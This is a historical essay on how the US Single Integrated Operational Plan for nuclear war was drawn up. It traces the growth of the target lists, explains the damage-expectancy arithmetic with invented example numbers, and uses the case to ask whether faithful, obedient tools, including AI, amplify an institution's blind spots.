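# Computerized nuclear war planning as a precedent for obedient AI in institutions

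## The war plan, its planners and the claim about obedient tools

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the United States' plan for general nuclear war. The first version, SIOP-62, was named for fiscal year 1962 and took effect on 1 April 1961. It called for the Air Force, Navy and Army to use their nuclear forces in one massive attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A staff at Offutt Air Force Base, outside Omaha, Nebraska, wrote the SIOP and revised it until the end of the Cold War. The government has never declassified a SIOP. Much of what outsiders know comes from staff histories, cables and memoranda that the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, obtained through years of requests and appeals. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (William Burr, 2004) collects the main papers on the plan's beginnings.

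Historians fault the SIOP's planners for assigning far more weapons than their purposes required and for leaving fire out of their damage calculations. Computers did some of the work, though at first less than the Air Force advertised. If the historians are right, the plan went wrong without any machine disobeying, which makes it a possible precedent for obedient AI in institutions.

### Why one plan, and why Omaha

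Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the Air Force command that held most American bombers and long-range missiles. It was under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads that advises the president and the Secretary of Defense. The regional commands, such as those for Europe and the Pacific, were at the same level as SAC, and each had units from several services.

In the late 1950s the nuclear stockpile grew fast and the weapons spread among all these commands. Each command made its own plans, so the same targets appeared in several of them, and conferences to resolve the overlap failed. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a former head of the Air Force, proposed one national target list and one integrated plan. He wanted SAC's commander to write the plan, since SAC operated most of the forces. The other services saw this as a threat to their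 control of their own weapons. The Navy had the most at stake because its Polaris submarines would soon carry nuclear missiles, and the Air Force wanted a single strategic command with authority over them.

Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told President Eisenhower that he had already had fifteen meetings with the Chiefs on targeting, which he called a "highly emotional subject", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Under the compromise Gates chose, the Air Force would not get the unified command it wanted, but SAC's commander would direct a new inter-service staff that drew up the target list and the war plan. The Air Force had argued that whoever kept the list needed "electronic computing machines of considerable capacity" at hand, which SAC had in Omaha, and Burr thinks this argument influenced Gates.

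Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, took his objections to Eisenhower on 11 August 1960. He argued that if another body wrote the list and the plan, the Chiefs would find it very hard to review either. He made the same point to Gates. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Burke insisted that the Chiefs have access to everything, down to the raw data. He told Gates that he also wanted to take the matter to the president to prevent a "snow job". Eisenhower sympathized with some of Burke's objections. But he was troubled by the split between the services over the first hours of a war and wanted the opening strike to be simultaneous, and he backed Gates.

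### From president to planner

Guidance here means the written instructions to the planners on what the plan had to achieve. In November 1958 Eisenhower heard a briefing on a retaliatory attack that put a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. It evidently appalled him, and he later ordered a comparison of different target systems, which officials called study 2009 after the number of the order. The guidance for SIOP-62 began with this study. The group that wrote it concluded that the United States would "prevail" only by attacking an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets. When Eisenhower discussed the study in February 1960, he worried about overkill but accepted it as a basis for planning.

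That August, the Joint Chiefs turned the optimum mix into a formal targeting policy, specifying how much damage the attack had to do and how reliably weapons had to arrive. An earlier draft had also ranked the kinds of target, but the final version did not. Burr supposes the Chiefs thought the people who prepared the plan should decide the ranking.

The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) drew up the plan. According to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007), all the services sent officers, but most came from the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and brought its methods with them. The staff's director, General Thomas Power, was also SAC's commander. So the command that would carry out most of the attack also took the lead in choosing targets and working out how many weapons each one needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept a liaison group in Omaha and the right of final approval,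 but they had only a few weeks at the end of 1960 to review the plan, which they approved in December.

This chain of guidance lasted for decades. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from the auditors who work for Congress, lists four steps and describes them as basically the same as in Eisenhower's day. The president sets objectives, the Secretary of Defense issues a policy document, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs writes detailed guidance from it, and the JSTPS builds the plan. In *Strategic Weapons* (2012), GAO found that the process for developing guidance had stayed consistent since then. The guidance became more detailed at each step. Presidential guidance was generally "quite broad", the Secretary's document ran to fewer than twenty pages, and the chairman's ran to about 250. The JSTPS then decided which installations to strike and with which weapons. Unelected officials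 therefore supplied much of the plan's substance. However, the auditors never saw the policy documents and could not confirm that the process worked as officials described it.

### What the planners did, and their terms

Analysts began each planning cycle by drawing up a target list from intelligence files, with each airfield, factory or headquarters entered as one installation. They grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and chose an aiming point for each island, called the desired ground zero (DGZ), so a single DGZ could cover several installations. Then they set the damage required for each target under the guidance and assigned weapons until the calculated odds of achieving it were good enough. Next they charted routes, timed the strikes so that one weapon would not destroy another on its way in, and wrote a timing sheet for each bomber or missile. Burr suggests that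 the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets. Finally, the staff war-gamed the attack on paper to project the damage. By 1991 a full cycle took about 18 months.

Three measures recur in that work. A damage criterion states the kind and severity of damage that counts as destroying a target, for example "severe damage" to a bomber base. Assurance of delivery is the required probability that a weapon reaches the point where its carrier releases it; for SIOP-62 the Chiefs set a minimum of 75 percent. Damage expectancy is the calculated probability that the target suffers the required damage once the planners have allowed for everything that can go wrong. In the simplest case, with one weapon and one target, it is a product:

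damage expectancy = P(weapon arrives) × P(weapon detonates) × P(required damage, if it detonates)

The GAO auditors noted that planners tended to make these estimates conservative because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. A conservative estimate assumes that more weapons will fail, so the plan tends to require more of them.

The last factor in the product depends on which kind of damage the planners count. A nuclear explosion does several kinds. Blast is the pressure wave, and the winds that come with it also push on structures. Engineers measure blast as overpressure, the pressure above the normal 14.7 pounds per square inch at sea level. Thermal radiation is heat from the explosion. It can ignite paper, wood and furnishings well beyond the area that blast flattens. Many fires that start together can become a mass fire, or firestorm, which burns a large area at once. Fallout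 is radioactive debris that settles afterwards, and a burst at the surface produces large quantities of it.

SIOP planners calculated damage from blast alone. They used vulnerability numbers, codes that rate how much blast a type of structure withstands, and had no comparable tool for fire. Burr (2004) explains in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* that Air Force analysts had built the system by the early 1950s and that it predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy.

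### Two histories

Most later writing on the subject starts from two works. One is David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), which traced overkill, the assignment of more destructive force than the stated purpose requires, to the growing power and independence of the Strategic Air Command. This, together with intelligence estimates that kept adding targets, let the Air Force develop plans for massive attack that neither the other services nor Eisenhower could restrain.

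In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden argues that the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing made it very good at predicting blast damage, while its knowledge of fire damage did not advance. As a result, she argues, the government underestimated how much damage its weapons would do and built far more than its war plans needed. She calls the cause an "organizational frame", meaning an organization's settled way of defining problems and what counts as a solution. In this report, a "blind spot" is something that matters to an organization's purpose but that its frame leaves out.

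The theses are compatible, but they differ on blame. Eden describes highly professional people making a mistake that their own competence kept them from seeing. Rosenberg describes a contest for power, in which a plan that demanded more weapons suited the command that would receive them. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the JSTPS from 1961 to 1963, gave an account that supports Rosenberg's. He recalled that the SAC people "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough", because overkill built up SAC's prestige and its budget. To the extent that Johnson was right, the surplus was not an error from SAC's point of view, and it can be explained without reference to computers.

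### The claim about tools

A faithful tool is one that carries out its users' instructions correctly, whatever the quality of the instructions. The claim at issue is that such a tool, in the hands of an organization with a blind spot, enlarges the organization's framing of its problem instead of correcting it. Applied to the SIOP, it breaks down into four statements:

1. The staff and its machines followed their instructions.
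2. The framing behind those instructions left out something important.
3. Computing enlarged the resulting error.
4. The tools did not bring the error to light.

Any of these can be false while the others hold.

The SIOP has little bearing on obedient tools if the staff who planned it did not follow their instructions, and the evidence on whether they did is mixed. A Joint Staff review from June 1964, published by the National Security Archive (2018), shows that policymakers still accepted the plan's huge strike options when the damage requirement for top-priority nuclear targets was 95 percent, so that part of the excess had approval from above. But the staff history of SIOP-62 that Burr published concedes that radiation from the strikes would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own dosage limits. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) adds that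 the plans later developed without reference to guidance from Presidents Carter and Reagan, and that civilians in the Pentagon began to correct this only in the mid-1980s. The machines could also have been obedient where the staff was not, since a computer may run every calculation correctly for officers who are stretching their orders.

Of the four statements, the claim that the framing left out something important looks the safest, because the planners left out fire damage. It still needs an argument, since a careful planner might reasonably leave out an effect that nobody can predict, and JSTPS analysts said in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur". If that was a sound judgment given the science of the day, which Eden disputes, the analysts were being prudent and the charge of blindness fails.

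Officers with card files and slide rules, given the same guidance and the same number of bombs, might have produced much the same plan. The claim that computing enlarged the error therefore needs evidence that machines let the planners handle more targets or justify more weapons, or perhaps that printed figures carried an authority that handmade ones would not have had. This is harder to show for the first plan, because a Navy inquiry in October 1960 put the computers' share of SAC's targeting work at less than 5 percent.

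The claim that the tools did not reveal the error can be trivially true, since a formula with no term for fire cannot calculate fire damage. The claim is more significant if the tools could have revealed the error but didn't, or if their output made it harder to see. It is weaker to the extent that critics used the planners' own methods against the plan, as some did by asking how many weapons the damage criteria would require for a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

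No author appears to have made all four statements about the SIOP and drawn the lesson for AI. The claim is an inference from the historians' work, and it would be unfair to attribute it to Rosenberg or Eden. Eden does generalize, but to other engineering failures: the *Titanic*, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed, and the World Trade Center, whose fireproofing was inadequate. Eden's later working paper, *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (2020), discusses nuclear planning alongside planning for pandemics.

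The closest argument to the claim concerns the Soviet Union. Blank (2021), in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, blames the war scare of 1983 largely on RYAN, a Soviet program whose predictions rested on false assumptions, and offers it to the Defense Department as a cautionary tale about AI. In Blank's case, too, software passed on a bad framing, but the error was a misreading of the enemy's intentions rather than a surplus of weapons. Lindsay (2023) focuses on organizations, arguing that armed forces that adopt AI will probably also adopt more institutionalized processes, with "unmanageable administrative complexity" and unappreciated human suffering among the unintended results. That could also describe the war planning in Omaha, but Lindsay is writing about chronic limited conflicts.

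Much of the public argument about AI and nuclear weapons is about whether a machine might start a war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that this fear draws attention away from more realistic threats. The SIOP belongs with the neglected cases, since SAC's computers helped prepare a plan that people then approved. But the comparison with AI has an obvious weakness. An intent-aligned AI, meaning a system that tries to do what its operators want, might raise the subject of fire unasked if it had reason to think they would want to know, which SAC's computers could not do in 1960.

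## How the target list was built and why it grew

Each aiming point in the SIOP began as an entry in an Air Force file almost fifteen years older than the plan. In January 1946, air intelligence analysts started an index of places that American bombers might attack, which they eventually called the Bombing Encyclopedia of the World. Limn's *The Bombing Encyclopedia of the World*, an essay on its origins, draws on lectures that James Lowe, who directed the research, gave at the Air War College in 1946 and 1948. Analysts plotted each potential target on a map, numbered it and punched coded facts about it onto an IBM card. Many of the facts were economic, such as how many people a plant employed, what materials it used and what it made. An analyst could run the cards through a tabulating machine to find the fighter factories near Moscow or all the plants in one district.

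Lowe wanted the machines to shorten lists, and the first machine-readable target file came with a method for excluding targets. A country might have 70,000 possible objectives, and he expected analysts to screen them down to "the 70 odd or 7" that the air force could reach and whose loss would matter most. He took the idea from the economists who picked targets in Germany and Japan during the Second World War. They looked for an industry on which the rest of the war economy depended, and asked how large its reserves were, how soon the armed forces would feel its loss, and whether the enemy could find a substitute.

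### How an installation got into the file

Clinard's *Developments in Air Targeting*, a classified article from 1959, put the file at some 2,000 entries in 1946 and over 78,000 by 1959. The starting figure is uncertain. According to *Bombing encyclopedia of the world* (2012), a post on the geographer's blog Geographical Imaginations, analysts punched cards for 5,594 targets in the first six months. Even from that higher figure, the file grew more than tenfold in thirteen years.

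Henry Nash, an analyst who nominated targets, later recalled that to get one accepted he had to write a "Significant Summary Statement", usually of fifty words or less, describing the target and its strategic importance. Nash became a professor of political science and wondered how he and his colleagues had done this work so calmly. He thought it was partly because the technical and quantitative side of the job held their attention, while what the weapons would do to people was incidental.

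In early 1957 the Joint Chiefs adopted a shorter compilation, the Target Data Inventory, as the basis for the nuclear part of each command's war plan. Its codes and reference numbers had to match those in the Encyclopedia, so the Air Force moved everything to one standard form. For each target, analysts entered codes for the machines, the target's name and location, its category, features such as roof area and output, references to maps and photographs, the sources, and the command that had nominated it. The Air Force kept a copy of the whole file on magnetic tape, from which a computer could list the airfields within range of a given aircraft or the plants in a single industry.

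Clinard thought the new file was a clear advance but saw a risk that analysts who spent their days coding facts for a machine would adopt "a mechanical approach to the information" and lose the feel for it that their judgments depended on.

### What SAC asked for in 1956

A file entry was only a candidate for attack. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) is an early account of how candidates became aiming points. The Joint Chiefs had asked for an estimate of the weapons needed for a war in 1959, and SAC began the estimate with the targets.

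SAC made destroying Soviet air power its first priority and systematically destroying whatever else supported the Soviet war effort its second. It defined air power broadly to include headquarters, fuel stores, depots, nuclear stockpiles and the aircraft industry as well as airfields. Air Force intelligence expected 5,975 targets in 4,500 areas by 1959. SAC derived 3,400 DGZs from its own version of this target system.

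Nearly a third of those, 1,055, were projections. Some stood for places that SAC believed existed but had not precisely located, and others were extrapolations from intelligence estimates. SAC also allowed for radar and anti-aircraft missile sites that the estimate had left out. It admitted that some low-priority targets had been assigned weapons "only because of the expressed desire of other commands". The commands had also agreed to duplicate some strikes on important airfields, in case one command failed to reach them.

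The second half of the study started instead from a fixed amount of bomb material, equivalent to 69,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and SAC worked out how many DGZs it could be sure of destroying with it. The answer was 1,209, little more than a third of the unrestricted figure. SAC therefore had two target lists for the same enemy in the same year, and they differed because the second was limited by the supply of bomb material.

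SAC stood to receive the weapons it was requesting, so there is reason to read the figure of 3,400 as what SAC wanted rather than as a neutral count of what a war would require.

### From 12,000 installations to a list of aiming points

By the time the JSTPS prepared its second plan, SIOP-63, target selection had become a fixed sequence of steps. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes the sequence used for that plan, which took effect in August 1962.

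The staff began with the Target Data Inventory, which then held about 12,000 installations of tactical or strategic value in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. One of the staff's divisions extracted the strategically significant ones that met the Joint Chiefs' criteria and put them in a database on computer tape. The staff then weighed each installation's relative worth within three tasks set by the guidance. Task I covered the forces that could deliver nuclear weapons, Task II covered other military targets outside the major urban areas, and Task III covered military targets inside those areas, together with selected industry and government controls.

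For SIOP-62 the staff had done this weighing with a "target point value system", and in 1961 the Joint Chiefs told it to study improvements. The Navy complained that the points served SAC's needs rather than those of all the commands. The declassified history does not include the scoring rules, so it does not show how the staff weighed a bomber base against a steel mill. The scores determined the order of priority in which planners received the DGZs for each task, and the attack would go down the list as far as the available weapons allowed. As far as the history shows, a low score reduced a target's priority but did not remove it from the list.

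After the weighing, computers formed the target islands and searched for the smallest number of DGZs that would meet the damage criteria. The staff tentatively put a weapon on each DGZ and checked the effects, including the damage to nearby cities and the radiation dose in friendly and satellite countries. Finally, it assigned each DGZ to a task and handed the list to the planners who matched it with bombers and missiles. The stages overlapped. Planners had assigned most of the weapons by 19 April 1962 but were still making changes in late May because new high-priority installations kept being added.

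### A small example

An invented example shows how the search for DGZs works. Eight installations lie along a straight valley. Each has a position, measured in kilometres from the western end, and a reach, the greatest distance at which a weapon of a given size would still do the required damage. Stronger structures have a shorter reach. An aiming point works for an installation if the distance between them is no greater than the installation's reach.

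| Installation | Position (km) | Reach (km) | Aiming points that work (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield | 4 | 3 | 1 to 7 |
| Command post | 5 | 1 | 4 to 6 |
| Fuel depot | 7 | 4 | 3 to 11 |
| Barracks | 9 | 5 | 4 to 14 |
| Aircraft factory | 25 | 3 | 22 to 28 |
| Rail yard | 28 | 2 | 26 to 30 |
| Power station | 30 | 4 | 26 to 34 |
| Tractor repair shop | 48 | 4 | 44 to 52 |

If *L* is the list, *x* an installation's position and *r* its reach, the task is:

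find the fewest points *p* such that every installation in *L* has at least one *p* with |*x* − *p*| ≤ *r*

A point at kilometre 5 works for the first four installations, and a point at kilometre 27 works for the next three. The repair shop needs its own point, say at kilometre 48. That makes three DGZs. Three is the minimum because the ranges for the command post, the rail yard and the repair shop do not overlap, so no single point can serve two of them.

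The search needs only three DGZs, whereas a planner who aimed at each installation separately would need eight. But the list *L* is an input to the calculation. One of the three DGZs is there only to cover the repair shop, and the search will keep providing for the shop however little it matters. An analyst can reduce the number to two by removing the shop from the list, but giving it the lowest possible score would change only its place in the queue.

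Adding an installation to the list can make the plan look more efficient. Suppose someone adds a warehouse at kilometre 26 with a reach of 4. The point at kilometre 27 already covers it, so the number of DGZs stays at three and the average number of installations per DGZ rises from 2.7 to 3. A hardened bunker at kilometre 30 with a reach of 1, however, would require a fourth DGZ, because no single point could cover both it and the aircraft factory.

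The example is simpler than the real calculation. It treats damage as certain within the reach and absent beyond it, whereas the planners used probabilities. It also ignores the combined effect of neighbouring explosions. In 1961, the Atlantic commander's representative on the staff objected that the real method did not fully account for this effect either.

Planners did ask which installations belonged on the list. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, traces the first plan's list back to more than 80,000 entries in the Bombing Encyclopedia. Planners cut these to 3,729 installations, rejecting over 95 percent, before the search for aiming points began. An installation's place on the list was open to question during this screening, and people inside the staff disagreed at this stage.

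Kennedy was told that all 3,729 targets were essential to attack. But according to Burr, the staff's own history of SIOP-62 divided the list into three groups: the minimum, which was the installations whose destruction the policy required; air defences that bombers had to destroy on the way; and "other targets" of value and opportunity. It is hard to see how every target was essential if some were additional to the minimum.

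### How large the lists were

Published numbers for American nuclear targets often mix up entries in a file of potential targets, installations that a plan would attack, and aiming points. The table lists them separately.

| Date | What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Files of potential targets** | | | |
| 1946 | Bombing Encyclopedia entries | some 2,000 | Clinard |
| 1959 | Bombing Encyclopedia entries | over 78,000 | Clinard |
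| 1961 | Bombing Encyclopedia entries | over 80,000 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| 1959 | Target Data Inventory entries | over 14,000 | Clinard |
| 1961–62 | Target Data Inventory installations | some 12,000 | Strategic Air Command |
| **Targets and installations for attack** | | | |
| 1956 | Targets that intelligence expected by 1959 | 5,975 | Strategic Air Command |
| 1961 | Installations in SIOP-62 | 3,729 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
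| **DGZs** | | | |
| 1956 | SAC's plan for 1959, unlimited bomb material | 3,400 | Strategic Air Command |
| 1956 | SAC's plan for 1959, limited bomb material | 1,209 | Strategic Air Command |
| Autumn 1960 | SIOP-62 in preparation | around 1,700 | Burr |
| 1960 | SIOP-62, from the staff history | 1,043 | Burr |
| September 1961 | SIOP-62, as briefed to Kennedy | 1,060 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The number of installations in the Inventory may have grown even though the later total is lower. The 14,000 entries of 1959 included over 9,000 installations and 4,500 populated places. If the later figure leaves out the populated places, the number of installations rose by about a third in three years.

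The gap between 1,043 and 1,060 could reflect changes the staff made throughout the plan's life. The figure of 1,700 is harder to reconcile with the other two. The staff may have merged aiming points as it worked, or 1,700 may come from a different way of counting.

Government reviewers deleted the numbers of strategic installations and DGZs for SIOP-63 before releasing the history. Burr found this puzzling, since a decades-old total spread over several countries could hardly do any harm. Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar of nuclear strategy, published totals for later decades, but they remain unconfirmed. The confirmed totals therefore end in 1962, well before the cuts of 1989 to 1991.

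During those years, all the growth was in the files. The Bombing Encyclopedia became perhaps forty times larger, while the first SIOP had fewer aiming points than SAC alone had requested five years earlier. The file's growth needs explaining, and so does the length of the attack list, which several commanders still thought was too long.

### Explanations for the growth

Satellite reconnaissance came too late to have filled the Encyclopedia. In 1959, Johnson's *Developments in Air Targeting* still described "aerospace vehicles" with cameras and sensors as a future source of data on an unheard-of scale. Much of the early material was not secret. Lowe had found facts about Japanese industry in the files of banks, insurance companies and religious organizations, and he described the problem as an avalanche of information rather than a shortage. Better photographs can also shorten a target list.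 SAC's 1,055 projected DGZs were placeholders for targets it had yet to find, and good photographs might have shown that some did not exist.

The growth of Soviet forces explains more of the list's growth. Johnson reported that the emphasis in targeting had moved from industry to military forces as Soviet nuclear strength increased, and each new bomber base or missile site was a reason for a new entry. But this cannot account for the 4,500 populated places in the Inventory, nearly a third of its entries in 1959, or for the many factories the analysts kept on file after the emphasis shifted.

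Proposing a target also took little effort. Fifty words from an analyst or a mark in the box for command interest could start the process, and the later work fell to other people. Every form needed careful coding, and in 1949 the Air Force was asking for money to hire more intelligence officers and analysts for the work. According to Clinard, the lists had become too long to handle on paper before the Air Force had computers, which was one reason it turned to them. The computers then made long lists easier to manage. The ease of proposing targets helps explain the size of the file, but it cannot explain the attack list by itself, because planners threw out nearly everything in the file.

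The breadth of the guidance had a more direct effect on the attack list. Eisenhower's "optimum mix" required both military and urban-industrial targets. The policy for SIOP-62 still called for a minimum list, but the staff had a good deal of discretion and used it to include more targets. In June 1961 the representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commanders complained that the method had produced too large a target system, and the Atlantic representative asked for the minimum list the policy required. General Power, who directed the staff, saw no need to overhaul the method.

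The growing stockpile is the best-supported explanation for the list's growth. Clinard writes that more destructive weapons had "made it necessary to extend the range of targeting" to places and installations that analysts had previously left out. Rosenberg's history describes the more expected direction, in which the targets a country needs to destroy determine the weapons it needs to build. The two accounts are compatible, and SAC's 1956 study contains both calculations, one deriving weapons from targets and the other deriving targets from bomb material. If each year's list justified more weapons and each year's weapons allowed more targets, neither figure would have been an independent check on the other.

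SIOP-62 worked in a similar way on a smaller scale. According to Burr, the alert force alone would have hit 725 targets, while the full force would have hit 1,060. In the briefing for Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said planners used the additional bombers and missiles partly to improve the odds against targets already under attack and partly "to expand target coverage". The first use allowed planners to send several weapons to the same DGZ, so the stockpile could grow without a matching increase in DGZs.

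In 1961 the Pacific commander's representative warned that, if nothing changed, SIOP-63 would be another plan in which the staff found a use for every weapon they were given. The guidance that arrived that October changed other parts of the plan, but it directed the staff to use the available forces to "maximize the achievement of the objectives". An officer who kept adding targets while weapons remained unassigned could reasonably believe he was following orders.

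## How required damage became thousands of weapons

Once the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff had a list of aiming points, it had to decide how many weapons to assign to each. Its officers used a short chain of probabilities that can be worked out by hand. The example below uses textbook formulas and mostly invented numbers, because the government still keeps many of the real ones secret.

### From a structure's strength to a probability

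The calculation begins with the vulnerability number, which in the system's developed form is a three-part code. The first part is a number that rates the pressure a structure can withstand, and each step up the scale means a fixed percentage more pressure. The second is a letter that indicates whether the structure fails mainly from overpressure or mainly from wind. The third is a digit that corrects for how long the blast lasts, since a bigger explosion pushes for longer as well as harder.

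An analyst uses this code and the weapon's explosive yield to work out the weapon's reach against that structure. As a rule of thumb, reach grows with the cube root of yield, so doubling the reach takes eight times the yield.

The weapon may still land too far away. Planners describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the weapons fall. For a small target at the aiming point, the textbook formula is:

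P(damage) = 1 − 0.5^((reach ÷ CEP)²)

With a reach of 5,000 feet, the probability of damage is 0.85 if the CEP is 3,000 feet, and damage is practically certain if the CEP is 600 feet. The reach is invented, but the two CEPs are the ends of the range that staff members proposed for the same group of aircraft, according to Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63.

The staff also used separate probabilities that a bomber or missile would launch as planned, that it would reach the target area and that its weapon would detonate. These did not account for enemy action, so planners needed further factors for losses to air defences and for bases that the Soviets might hit first. If all of these multiply to 0.7, which we can call the chance of arrival, the damage expectancy of one weapon is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.6.

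### How many weapons a requirement takes

If planners send *n* weapons to a target and each has the same chance *p* of success, the target escapes only if every weapon fails:

chance of the required damage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Weapons sent | Chance of the required damage | Gain from the last weapon | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 points | none of those below |
| 2 | 84% | 24 points | 75% |
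| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points | 90% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points | 97% |

A requirement of 75 percent therefore takes two weapons, 90 percent takes three and 97 percent takes four. Because planners can assign only whole weapons, the result usually exceeds the requirement. For example, the two weapons assigned to meet the 75 percent requirement achieve 84 percent.

Solving the formula for *n* shows how much depends on the requirement itself:

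*n* = log(1 − requirement) ÷ log(1 − *p*)

Before rounding, a 99 percent requirement takes exactly twice as many weapons as a 90 percent one, whatever the value of *p*, and a 70 percent requirement takes about half as many. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, heard the same ratios when he visited Omaha in February 1961. According to Burr, Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told him that lowering the requirement from 90 percent to 70 would halve the force the plan needed, and that raising it to 99 would double it. Changing that one number in the instructions could therefore double the force without any error in arithmetic.

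The formula assumes that weapons fail independently, but real failures can share a cause. If intelligence had the wrong location for an airfield, a fourth bomb would miss it for the same reason as the first three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that planners assigned different kinds of bombers and missiles, from different bases, to the same target. This would have removed some shared causes, but not a wrong location. To the extent that failures still shared a cause, the last weapons on each target added even less than the table suggests.

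### What SIOP-62 assigned

The released documents give totals for the first plan at several dates. The last column divides weapons by DGZs.

| Date and force | Weapons | DGZs | Weapons per DGZ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, alert force, plan in preparation | 1,459 | 654 | 2.2 | Burr |
| April 1961, alert force | 1,706 | 725 | 2.4 | Burr |
| April 1961, full force | 3,240 | 1,060 | 3.1 | Burr |
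| September 1961, full force | 3,267 | 1,060 | 3.1 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The alert force could launch on short warning. The rest, called the follow-on force, needed hours to get ready. It added 1,534 weapons to the attack but only 335 DGZs. Even if each new DGZ received as many weapons as the average DGZ in the alert plan, almost 750 weapons would be left for places the alert force was already attacking.

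The staff's own history lists 1,043 DGZs, 706 of them in the Soviet Union according to Burr, instead of 1,060. The dates suggest that later revisions to the plan account for the difference, which is under 2 percent, though no released document confirms this. The history covers the plan's preparation, which ended in December 1960, while the higher number comes from a cable of 28 April 1961. By then the staff was already revising the plan, partly because half of SAC's bombers were to go on ground alert.

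The staff achieved an average delivery assurance of 85 percent, against a required minimum of 75. Some of that gap may come from rounding up to whole weapons. With the invented arrival chance of 0.7, one weapon gives 70 percent assurance and two give 91. But rounding cannot explain the highest figures. In November 1960 Admiral Burke complained that the staff wanted 97 percent assurance for 202 DGZs. The staff later reduced that group to seven and set a goal of 95 percent for another 215 DGZs, according to the author Fred Kaplan, whom Burr cites. In the invented example, this change would not reduce the number of weapons, because either goal takes three.

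The Defense Atomic Support Agency, a Pentagon body that studied nuclear weapons' effects, calculated what one high-yield and one low-yield weapon would do to an industrial complex. It concluded that the alert force would cause the required damage without greatly exceeding it. This supports the planners, although the study covered only the alert force and the plan often assigned several weapons to one target.

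Casualty estimates depended on how much of the force was used and on who made them. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs expected the full force to kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog. The alert force alone would have killed some 80 million in the Soviet Union. The Chiefs also expected 2.6 million casualties in Poland, where the Soviets had air defence sites. Kaplan found a higher estimate, 285 million dead in the Soviet Union and China together.

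In July 1961, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which had earlier produced study 2009, gave Kennedy much lower numbers. It estimated that 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China after a month, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The subcommittee assumed a war in 1963 that began with a Soviet surprise attack, so its numbers are for a different strike. Planners also concentrated on blast, so estimates based on their methods were probably too low.

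Cities accounted for only about 151 of the 1,060 DGZs, but leaving them out would not have prevented most of the deaths. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) cites a 1962 estimate that a strike on both military and urban targets would kill 70 million Soviets. The Defense Department estimated that ground bursts on military targets alone would kill 55 million.

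### Three weapons for a city like Nagasaki

During his visit to Omaha, McNamara asked how many weapons the staff would assign under its criteria to a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The staff's answer was three 80-kiloton weapons, while York's was weapons totalling one megaton. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had a yield of 22 kilotons, so the weapons in the staff's answer had eleven times its explosive power and those in York's had about forty-five times.

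Burr's documents do not show how the staff arrived at three weapons, but there are two obvious explanations. If one 80-kiloton weapon could destroy the target but had only a 0.6 chance of success, the staff would need three to meet a 90 percent requirement. They may also have needed to cover a larger area. For cities, Burr infers from a censored draft of the guidance that the planners needed a 90 percent probability of destroying half the industrial floor space. By the cube-root rule, an 80-kiloton weapon reaches about 1.5 times as far as a 22-kiloton one and covers 2.4 times the area, so three side by side would cover about seven times the area of a single 22-kiloton weapon.

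The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planners, because the 1945 bomb is known to have reached a city. Even so, its crew had set out to bomb Kokura and went on to Nagasaki only because they could not see the target. Planners who had to promise a result in advance had good reason to send more than one weapon. This may justify the number of weapons but not their size, since each was almost four times as powerful as the bomb that had been enough in 1945.

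Sending spares also causes harm that the damage formula leaves out. If three weapons each have a 0.7 chance of arriving, there is a 78 percent chance that at least two will hit the city. McNamara noticed this problem during the briefing. If planners aimed four weapons at a DGZ to be sure that one arrived, several would probably get through, and he thought the fallout could be "fantastic".

To estimate the radiation dose in friendly countries from SIOP-62, planners assumed that one weapon would arrive at each DGZ, according to Strategic Air Command's history. Their count of the weapons needed allowed for most of them failing, but their fallout estimates left out any additional weapons that arrived. Both assumptions made a large attack easier to justify.

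### What SIOP-63 and SIOP-64 required

For SIOP-63 the Joint Chiefs asked for a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites, missile submarine bases, nuclear storage and similar targets. They also wanted to set aside enough weapons to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the hundred largest cities of the Soviet Union and China. The floor-space figure set only the size of that force, not its targets.

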